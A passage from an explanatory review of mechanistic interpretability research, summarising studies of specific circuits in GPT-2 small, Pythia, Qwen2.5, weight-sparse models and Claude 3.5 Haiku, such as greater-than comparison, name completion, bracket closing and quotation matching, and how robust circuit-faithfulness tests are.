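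$$\text{contribution to the logit of } y = \sum_k a_k(s)\,w_k(y)$$

A neuron that makes every year above 30 more likely would work for a start year of 30 but not one of 60. If another neuron does the same for years above 60, and each is most active for start years near its own cutoff, their combined cutoff moves with the start year. The real neurons have messier patterns, but the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 add up to an imperfect version of "greater than", and adding more neurons makes the cutoff sharper.

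In the main test, Hanna and colleagues gave the circuit the real prompt and the rest of the model the "01" prompt. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones. These results are good evidence that the circuit contains the most important parts.

It is less clear how the MLP layers use the year. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors that reach them fall in order of start year, which suggests the layers use its position on a number line. But removing those two dimensions changed little. A stronger intervention removed all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' output, and the score was still 64.7%.

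The circuit also handles some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of numbers, but 90.3% after the researchers added another MLP layer and two more heads.

GPT-2 small sometimes uses its greater-than circuit when the answer should be a smaller number. It completes "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" with a larger number, for example, and makes the same mistake with years BC. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the answer should be larger, the model uses different components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. The MLP layers could even contain a lookup table of which years follow which, activated by text that resembles a range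 of dates.

Gould and colleagues later found that the successor head's bias towards later items is another source of "greater than" behaviour in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 small, the attention heads only copy the year and the MLP layers do the comparison, whereas the bias in Pythia is present in one head's OV circuit. Gould and colleagues didn't test the successor head on ranges of years, so the two models may complete those in the same way.

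### Choosing a pronoun and closing a bracket

Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the input to everything outside it in only one way. Bushnaq and colleagues show how misleading such tests can be. They traced two predictions through the rank-one weight pieces of their four-layer model and made two versions of each circuit. In the first, the selected pieces only had to produce the right answer with all the others removed. In the second, they also had to produce it when the others were removed adversarially, as in the method's training.

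In the pronoun case, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The first version of the circuit has just six pieces, which form two pathways:

- **From "princess" to "her".** Pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", among other words associated with women. The last attention layer copies this information to "lost" as part of its ordinary previous-token behaviour and raises "her".
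- **From "lost" to a pronoun.** Pieces in a later MLP layer respond to the verb and raise pronouns that could follow it.

Removing the last piece of the first pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the pathway matters. But the six pieces are far from the whole mechanism. When run alone, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. The probability falls below 0.0005 under adversarial removal. The six pieces raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that promote different words.

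The second version has 150 pieces and keeps a probability of 0.443 under the same attack. That is still below 0.586, so even this circuit is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it.

The second version for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions. The six-piece circuit for "his" uses pieces that are less specific to gender, and it predicted "his" when the researchers ran the princess prompt through it. They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something in the text indicates a woman. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of sentences.

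In the bracket case, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The main steps are:

1. Attention in layer 1 brings information about "<" to the position of "v". It does so partly through the previous-token pair of weight pieces and partly through attention to syntax boundaries.
2. In layer 2, this information helps to form a query that finds an opening delimiter, and attention copies over which kind it was.
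3. MLP pieces in layers 2 and 3 raise the logit of ">".

Ablations in the full model support this order. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing those in layer 2 lowers it to 0.02 and raises the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model then still predicts a closing bracket, but often the wrong kind. Removing the two most important MLP pieces together lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046.

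The bracket circuit has 14 pieces in the first version and 158 in the second. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 attention outputs from the 158-piece circuit. In the ordinary test, which simply removes the pieces outside the circuit, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1, which wrongly suggested that layer 1 doesn't matter. Under adversarial removal, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 measured in the full model.

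Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits. The greater-than circuit is somewhat less exposed, because Hanna and colleagues patched components one at a time and didn't search for a small set that happened to score well. But the 89% figure doesn't rule out that the circuit omits components that usually suppress wrong answers.

Each circuit in the two case studies explains only one prediction on one prompt. The links between pieces come from gradients, which estimate how strongly one piece affects another on that prompt. The gradients don't describe how the pieces' signals combine, so nobody could compute the model's answer from the diagram alone.

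### Closing a quotation in a sparse model

Ordinary models are hard to untangle, so one option is to train a less tangled model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, does this with GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, the method sets all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

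One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this consists of 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, one dimension of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The algorithm has three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
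2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, and the sign of that signal determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

As in an induction head, one signal determines where the head attends and another determines what it copies, but here each signal is a single number.

The circuit solves the task almost perfectly when the researchers replace the activation of every node outside it with that node's average. Across their 20 tasks, deleting the circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damages performance. The circuits are about 16 times smaller than those the same pruning method finds in dense models (ones with mostly nonzero weights) that predict code equally well.

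The quotation circuit is only partly separate from the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated text.

Another circuit from the paper decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Knowing this algorithm let the researchers predict two errors. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it only once. Both errors occurred in the intact model, and the dilution error also occurred in dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions of new failures are stronger evidence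 for an algorithm than another ablation on the original prompts.

This circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified description omits 59 other components with another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. If the total number of parameters stays fixed, making the model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

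A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights without starting from a task. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70m. According to the paper, however, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

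### Ordinary models and models built to be readable

A single head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, almost all of them nonzero. A label such as "lowers the logit of a repeated word" summarises what those weights usually do together, but it always leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. Copy suppression, for example, doesn't account for 23% of L10H7's effect. The quotation circuit has only nine weights, so a reader can follow all of them and check that they produce the stated algorithm.

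The drawback is that a readable model may not work like an ordinary one. To compare them, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon. The quotation mark result suggests that the dense model has a similar signal, although the joint training had pushed the two models to match. It doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses the signal through a similar circuit.

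The contrast between 9 connections for a quotation mark and 158 weight pieces for a bracket doesn't show how much simpler the sparse model is, because both the tasks and the tests differ. The quotation task offers only two answers, while ">" has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The quotation circuit had to work with everything else held at its average, which is closer to the test that the bracket circuit passed with 14 pieces than to the adversarial search, which required 158. Running that search on the quotation circuit would show whether nine connections are enough.

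| Function | Model | Strongest test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next item in a series | Pythia-1.4B (L12H0), with similar heads in other models | L12H0 contributed more than any other head on all 64 counting prompts | The mod-10 account fails for days and letters, and the head has other functions |
| Lower the logit of a predicted word that has already appeared | GPT-2 small (L10H7) | A version that only suppresses copies keeps 76.9% of the head's direct effect | The account doesn't predict when or how strongly the head suppresses a word |
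| Complete a range with a later year | GPT-2 small | The circuit keeps about 89% of the score when the rest of the model receives "01" | The model also gives later years where earlier ones are correct |
| Close an angle bracket | Four-layer model with 67 million parameters | Removing two MLP pieces lowers ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 | It explains one prompt, and most of the 158 pieces have no worked-out role |
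| Choose "her" or "his" | The same four-layer model | 150 pieces keep "her" at 0.443 under adversarial removal, against 0.586 in the full model | The simple six-piece account fails the same test |
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | Weight-sparse model trained on Python | 12 nodes and 9 edges solve the task almost perfectly with all other nodes at their averages | Ordinary models may use a different circuit |

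## How do small circuits combine into larger behaviour?

Several of the heads described so far work together in the best-studied larger circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The model must detect that "John" has appeared twice and then output the other name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour back from the logits, using path patching to find one group of heads at a time. Their prompts fill 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On average, the logit of the right name is 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

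### From "John" to "Mary"

The signal passes through four groups of heads:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 write a vector that stands for "'John' came before me". The induction heads read it.
2. At the second "John", induction heads such as L5H5 and L6H9 match that vector and attend to "went". Duplicate-token heads such as L3H0 attend directly to the first "John". Both types write that the name is a repeat and where it stood before, and the S-inhibition heads read this.
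3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the name-mover heads read it. ("S" stands for the subject, John.)
4. Also at "to", the name-mover heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 attend to names and raise their logits. The copied information lowers their attention to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary".

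Each link changes a different input of the later heads. The previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values that the S-inhibition heads copy, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. Li later found signs in the weights of the link from L4H11 to the induction heads. Path patching gives causal evidence for this link, because interrupting it lowers the logit difference.

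On their own, the induction heads would raise the logit of "went", which followed "John" the first time, but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode that position.

They did test what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by replacing those heads' output with their output from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the signal still carries the name "John", but it points to the place where "Mary" stands in the original. The table shows the average logit difference in favour of the right name:

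| Name in the signal | Signal points to John's place | Signal points to Mary's place |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the name and position in the signal conflict, the position has more influence. If the signal contains the name "John" but Mary's position, the model prefers "John", the name it should avoid. The position information comes mainly from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing it in their output caused a drop at least 88% as large as changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name information in their output caused less than 8%.

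### What the 26 heads leave out

The full circuit has 26 heads: the 3 name movers and 4 S-inhibition heads, plus 2 previous-token heads, 3 duplicate-token heads, 4 induction heads, 2 negative name movers and 8 backup name movers. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues later explained their behaviour as copy suppression.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to do the same work. Only four of the eight backups normally behave like name movers, and some of the others copy both names or favour "John". The negative heads also suppress copying less strongly, which contributes to the recovery.

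When every attention head outside the circuit is held at its average output, the logit difference is 0.46 lower than in the full model, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. This score is a poor guide to whether the list of heads is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads comes even closer, within 0.1 of the full model.

A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares their performance. The results stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or one whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. Every MLP layer stayed active in all these experiments, and the model can't do the task without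 the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore accounts for how attention heads select a name, but not for what the MLP layers contribute, even on the templates the researchers used to build it.

### The same heads in a second task

If every task had its own heads, a complete set of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads shared across tasks in GPT-2 Medium. They first found that this model also has the name-completion circuit, with small differences. Its one active negative head, L19H1, attends only to the second "John" and matters more than any other head.

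They compared this circuit with the circuit for a colour task. After one worked example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second "pencil" to the first. "Content gatherer" heads carry information about the question to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour from the list.

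Of the 32 heads important in at least one of the two tasks, 25 (78%) are important in both. The main difference is that the colour task uses three content gatherers in place of three inhibition heads and L19H1. The overlap depends on the cutoff, which was the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Merullo and colleagues also chose the colour task because they expected it to need similar steps. In GPT-2 small, however, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with name completion.

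A head could also appear in two circuits but do something different in each. A repair experiment tests this. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. If they work as they do in name completion, directing them to the wrong colours should steer the mover heads to the right one.

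Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and L19H1 to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

Part of this gain was inevitable because L19H1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are a better test because they work mainly through the mover heads. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the name-completion circuit. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads affect the movers in the same way in both tasks. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend.

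### Narrow channels between heads

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can write to 64 of them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how many of these dimensions one head uses to send a signal to another. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\,\lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

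The earlier head writes with the matrix $W_1$, the later head reads with the matrix $W_2$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures a matrix's size. The score is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and pairs of heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs.

Singular value decomposition made the result much clearer by splitting each head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one parts, each of which writes along a single line. In L8H6, an S-inhibition head, one part scored five standard deviations above the average part for its connection to the name mover L9H9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two parts that stood out.

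To test these parts, the researchers measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring part of one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though the effect was small for L7H3. They also replaced a head's whole output with a chosen point on its line. In L8H10, moving the point one way made L9H9 attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made L9H9 attend less to the second. This happened whichever name was the right answer, so the line encodes position, consistent with the earlier result that position matters more than the name.

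The duplicate-token head L3H0 uses two parts to signal to the S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel from previous-token heads to induction heads. One likely reason is that a single number can distinguish the first name from the second, but identifying one previous token among 50,000 takes many more dimensions.

A narrow channel should also have limited capacity. One test of this is a task in which the model has to recall an item from a list. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows, and its accuracy depends heavily on where the item appears. Part of the mechanism uses a three-dimensional space in which different regions correspond to different places in the list, and long lists crowd this space. Interventions based on the mechanism often raised accuracy by more than 20%. The result is useful because it connects a detail of the weights to an error that is hard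 to explain from the prompts alone.

Later research looks for such signals without starting from a known circuit. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding low-dimensional features that cause heads to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and shows how much of a score those features leave unexplained.

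### A two-step answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues traced attention heads but did not analyse the MLP layers. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that does nearly the opposite, explaining the MLP layers in terms of features and taking the attention patterns as given. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. One prompt in the paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer.

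The method draws an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers. This tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP layers will output. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
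2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model, and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate the edges. The strength of an edge is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight that connects it to the later one. Since attention is fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
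4. Prune the graph. The standard settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin", so the chain and the shortcut each explain part of the answer.

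The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce the capital of California. Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked but required stronger interventions.

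Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a measured success rate, and the published cases come from the successful quarter. Even in those cases, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For a smaller 18-layer model, the largest replacement model without error terms predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding error terms removes this mismatch, but nobody can interpret them.

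### Why the heads attend where they do

With attention fixed, an attribution graph shows what moves between positions but not why. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", for example, and the original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half in July 2025. They write the vectors at the two positions as sums of features, so that the attention score also becomes a sum:

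$$x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n \; f_m W_{QK} f_n^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the strength of feature $f_m$ at the current position, and $\beta_n$ is the strength of feature $f_n$ at the attended position. Each term is one pair of features' contribution to the score. The exact formula also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors.

Researchers found the two steps of induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", some attention heads read "Aunt" and write a feature for "the last token was 'Aunt'". At the second "Aunt", other heads use this feature to attend back to "Sally" and copy it.

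However, the matching is more complicated than in small models. The heads in the first step attend to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matches one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues studied respond mainly to distance instead. Distance may matter here too, since Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position. In the second step, the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

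To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they kept the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Other heads had apparently been compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

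The same team's next tool, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026), examines what a head does on ordinary text. The team again studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found examples that support both sides of the argument about reuse. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches words by sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break exactly as an ordinary induction head would, so only the matching rule differs.

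An early head, by contrast, has three unrelated functions. It joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps measure the length of a line. If this head appeared in the circuits for two tasks, that wouldn't show that the tasks share an operation. In a third case, it is unclear whether the head has one function or several. The researchers had first studied it as a way to answer multiple-choice questions, but the texts that activated it most contained no such questions. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single general function, though they don't have a description precise enough to test.

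Attention patterns can hide how heads combine. One head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a", and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Editing one piece of a model

Another way to test a claimed mechanism is to change it by hand and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons in their 67-million-parameter model. They found six weight pieces in the layer 2 MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the ":" in ":)", and nearly or completely inactive on the same character elsewhere.

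One experiment kept the direction that a single piece of the model reads, but replaced the vector it writes with one that raises the logit of "o". If the piece detects emoticons, the edited model should complete them as surprised faces, such as ":o", and treat other colons as before.

The hand edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, a standard way to change a model's behaviour by adding a small trained matrix to its weights. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, the adapter did better on both.

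This supports the description of what the piece detects. It provides little evidence of what the piece normally contributes to the prediction, because the edit discarded the original output vector. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They think hand edits may be useful when there are too few labelled examples to train an adapter.

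### How far a stock of known parts could go

Merullo and colleagues hope that a fairly small number of general building blocks could explain much of what large models do. The best evidence comes from attention. Previous-token copying followed by induction appears in both GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the link between inhibition and mover heads works in two different tasks. Knowing these parts also let researchers predict the effects of new interventions.

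The rest of the computation looks less general. Most of the 158 weight pieces that help Bushnaq and colleagues' model close one angle bracket seem specialised for brackets and other closing marks. If larger models are similar, a short list of shared operations would leave very many specialised parts to explain. Most of a model's computation is still outside any named circuit, and even the name-completion circuit leaves out the MLP layers.

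More circuits would help only if researchers can combine them. Suppose that the pieces in set $S_1$ explain the answer to prompt $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the answer to $x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues want the two sets together to give the right output on both prompts:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

If two circuits don't work when the parts of both are kept, each explanation holds only while parts in the other are switched off, which never happens in the real model. The training method aims to make circuits work together, but the researchers don't know whether the current decomposition is robust enough, or how much robustness they need. A first test could keep the parts of both the bracket and pronoun circuits, remove everything else adversarially, and check whether the model still closes the bracket and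 still uses "her" for the princess's crown.

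## Do the accounts survive other prompts, other models and stricter tests?

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit using 15 sentence templates and one small model, and they scored it with one kind of ablation. The evidence for most of the other circuits is similarly narrow. Later researchers have varied the prompts, models and tests, usually for the name-completion circuit because it is the best studied.

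### Repeating the second name

The usual summary of the circuit is a three-step procedure: find all the names, drop any that appear twice, and output the one left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this procedure can't work. One kind begins with John and Mary going to the store, adds "Mary was happy", and ends with "John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice, so dropping the repeated ones leaves no name to output. A longer version mentions "Mary" three times.

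They gave 200 prompts of each kind to GPT-2 small and to the 26-head circuit run alone. The table shows the average logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model gets worse as "Mary" appears more often, but with two mentions it still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". The original circuit does better than the model on both new kinds of prompt, and with three mentions its logit difference is 259% of the model's. A faithful circuit would get worse where the model does, so outperforming the model is a failure here, even though the circuit gives the right answer.

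Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it, and called the effect "S2 Hacking", after S2, the second "John". To run a circuit alone, researchers hold every path outside it at an average value. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the test therefore blocks the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The duplicate-token heads can mark only "John" as repeated, so the name movers avoid it and the circuit gives the right answer.

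The effect shows up in the heads' attention. In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. The difference starts at the duplicate-token head L3H0 and reaches L8H6 through the induction heads L5H5 and L5H9.

The previous-token heads behave almost the same in the circuit and the model. This is expected, because they copy a name to the next position whether or not the name comes up again. At the word after the first "John", the causal mask also hides the rest of the prompt, so a later repeat of "Mary" can't affect them there. L2H2 is a partial exception, because in both the circuit and the model it favours whichever name comes first in the prompt, while L4H11 treats the two names about equally.

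Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching to see how the full model handles the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for the second "Mary" and 20 for the second and third together. With three mentions of "Mary", the added connections bring the circuit's score much closer to the model's. With two, the gap shrinks only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.50, and the circuit now scores below the model instead of above it. Nainani and colleagues see this as strong generalisation. That is a fair description of the heads, but the three-step procedure doesn't generalise, because it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The added connections mainly explain why the model gets worse, because they let the S-inhibition heads suppress "Mary" as well.

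The reason it still prefers "Mary" is only partly clear. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, but the paper doesn't explain why. L2H2's preference may contribute, since the model does better when "Mary" comes first.

Changing the template can also change what a head responds to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Franco and colleagues traced a separate name-completion circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into families that matched the templates, and one name-mover head could use quite different signals in different families while still copying a name. Most automated methods would miss such families. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they average each connection's importance over all the prompts and return a single circuit, without checking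 that the model processes the prompts in the same way.

### Other models and other stages of training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used the Pythia models to study name completion, ranges of years, gendered pronouns, and the choice between "is" and "are". Pythia's developers released 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Across 300 billion tokens of training, the paper measured these behaviours in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion.

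Different heads can perform the same function at different points in training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its function near the end of training, just as L11H0 became more of a successor head. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the name-completion circuit:

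- from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the logits;
- from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers;
- from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads.

Each link's share is the effect of ablating the expected heads divided by the effect of ablating every head that could affect the same target. Once the circuit had formed, these shares remained stable in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link to the logits.

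This is good evidence that the same links matter in all these models. But a share of 50% means that other heads account for half the effect, and the test covers only links already known from GPT-2 small, so it wouldn't reveal an additional mechanism. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, so agreement among them is less informative than agreement between model families.

The circuits differ in some details too. Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads for the task, while the larger models do. In GPT-2 small, the copy suppression heads lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. In Pythia these heads help, because the model already strongly predicts both names when they act, and they lower the logit of the name that appears more often.

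Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, up to about 7 billion parameters in each family. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one after another until a behaviour had lost 80% of its strength. For name completion, this took two to five heads in Pythia but one in each Qwen2.5 model. For continuing a repeated sequence, it took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but two to six in Qwen2.5.

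Venkatesh concludes that the attention design matters more than size, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume. The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Zeroing one shared set of values in these Qwen2.5 models affects six or seven heads at once, which could account for part of the contrast. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for name completion is in the first layer, where a head receives only the tokens themselves as input, so it can't be a name mover that relies on a signal from the S-inhibition heads.

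Removing a first-layer head also destroyed these models' ability to recall facts, such as the capital of France, which suggests that the removal damages everything the later layers build on. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, so they don't rule this out. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods, so the study can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

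There is less public evidence for much larger models. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the standard techniques still located the important components, but their meaning was only partly clear. Anthropic has published attribution graphs and analyses of individual heads for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These explain selected prompts but don't follow a circuit through training, as Tigges and colleagues did with Pythia. They are also only indirect evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

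### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what replacement value to use, and whether to ablate at every token. They reviewed seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same set of choices.

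Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the name-completion circuit by replacing whole heads with their average activations at chosen token positions. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. It fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. It rose when they ablated connections instead of heads. When they ablated connections at chosen positions, the median score was well above 100%. They find this result especially worrying because this version of the test comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

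Even the arithmetic makes a difference. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = \frac{2}{2.25} \approx 89\%$$

while dividing before averaging gives

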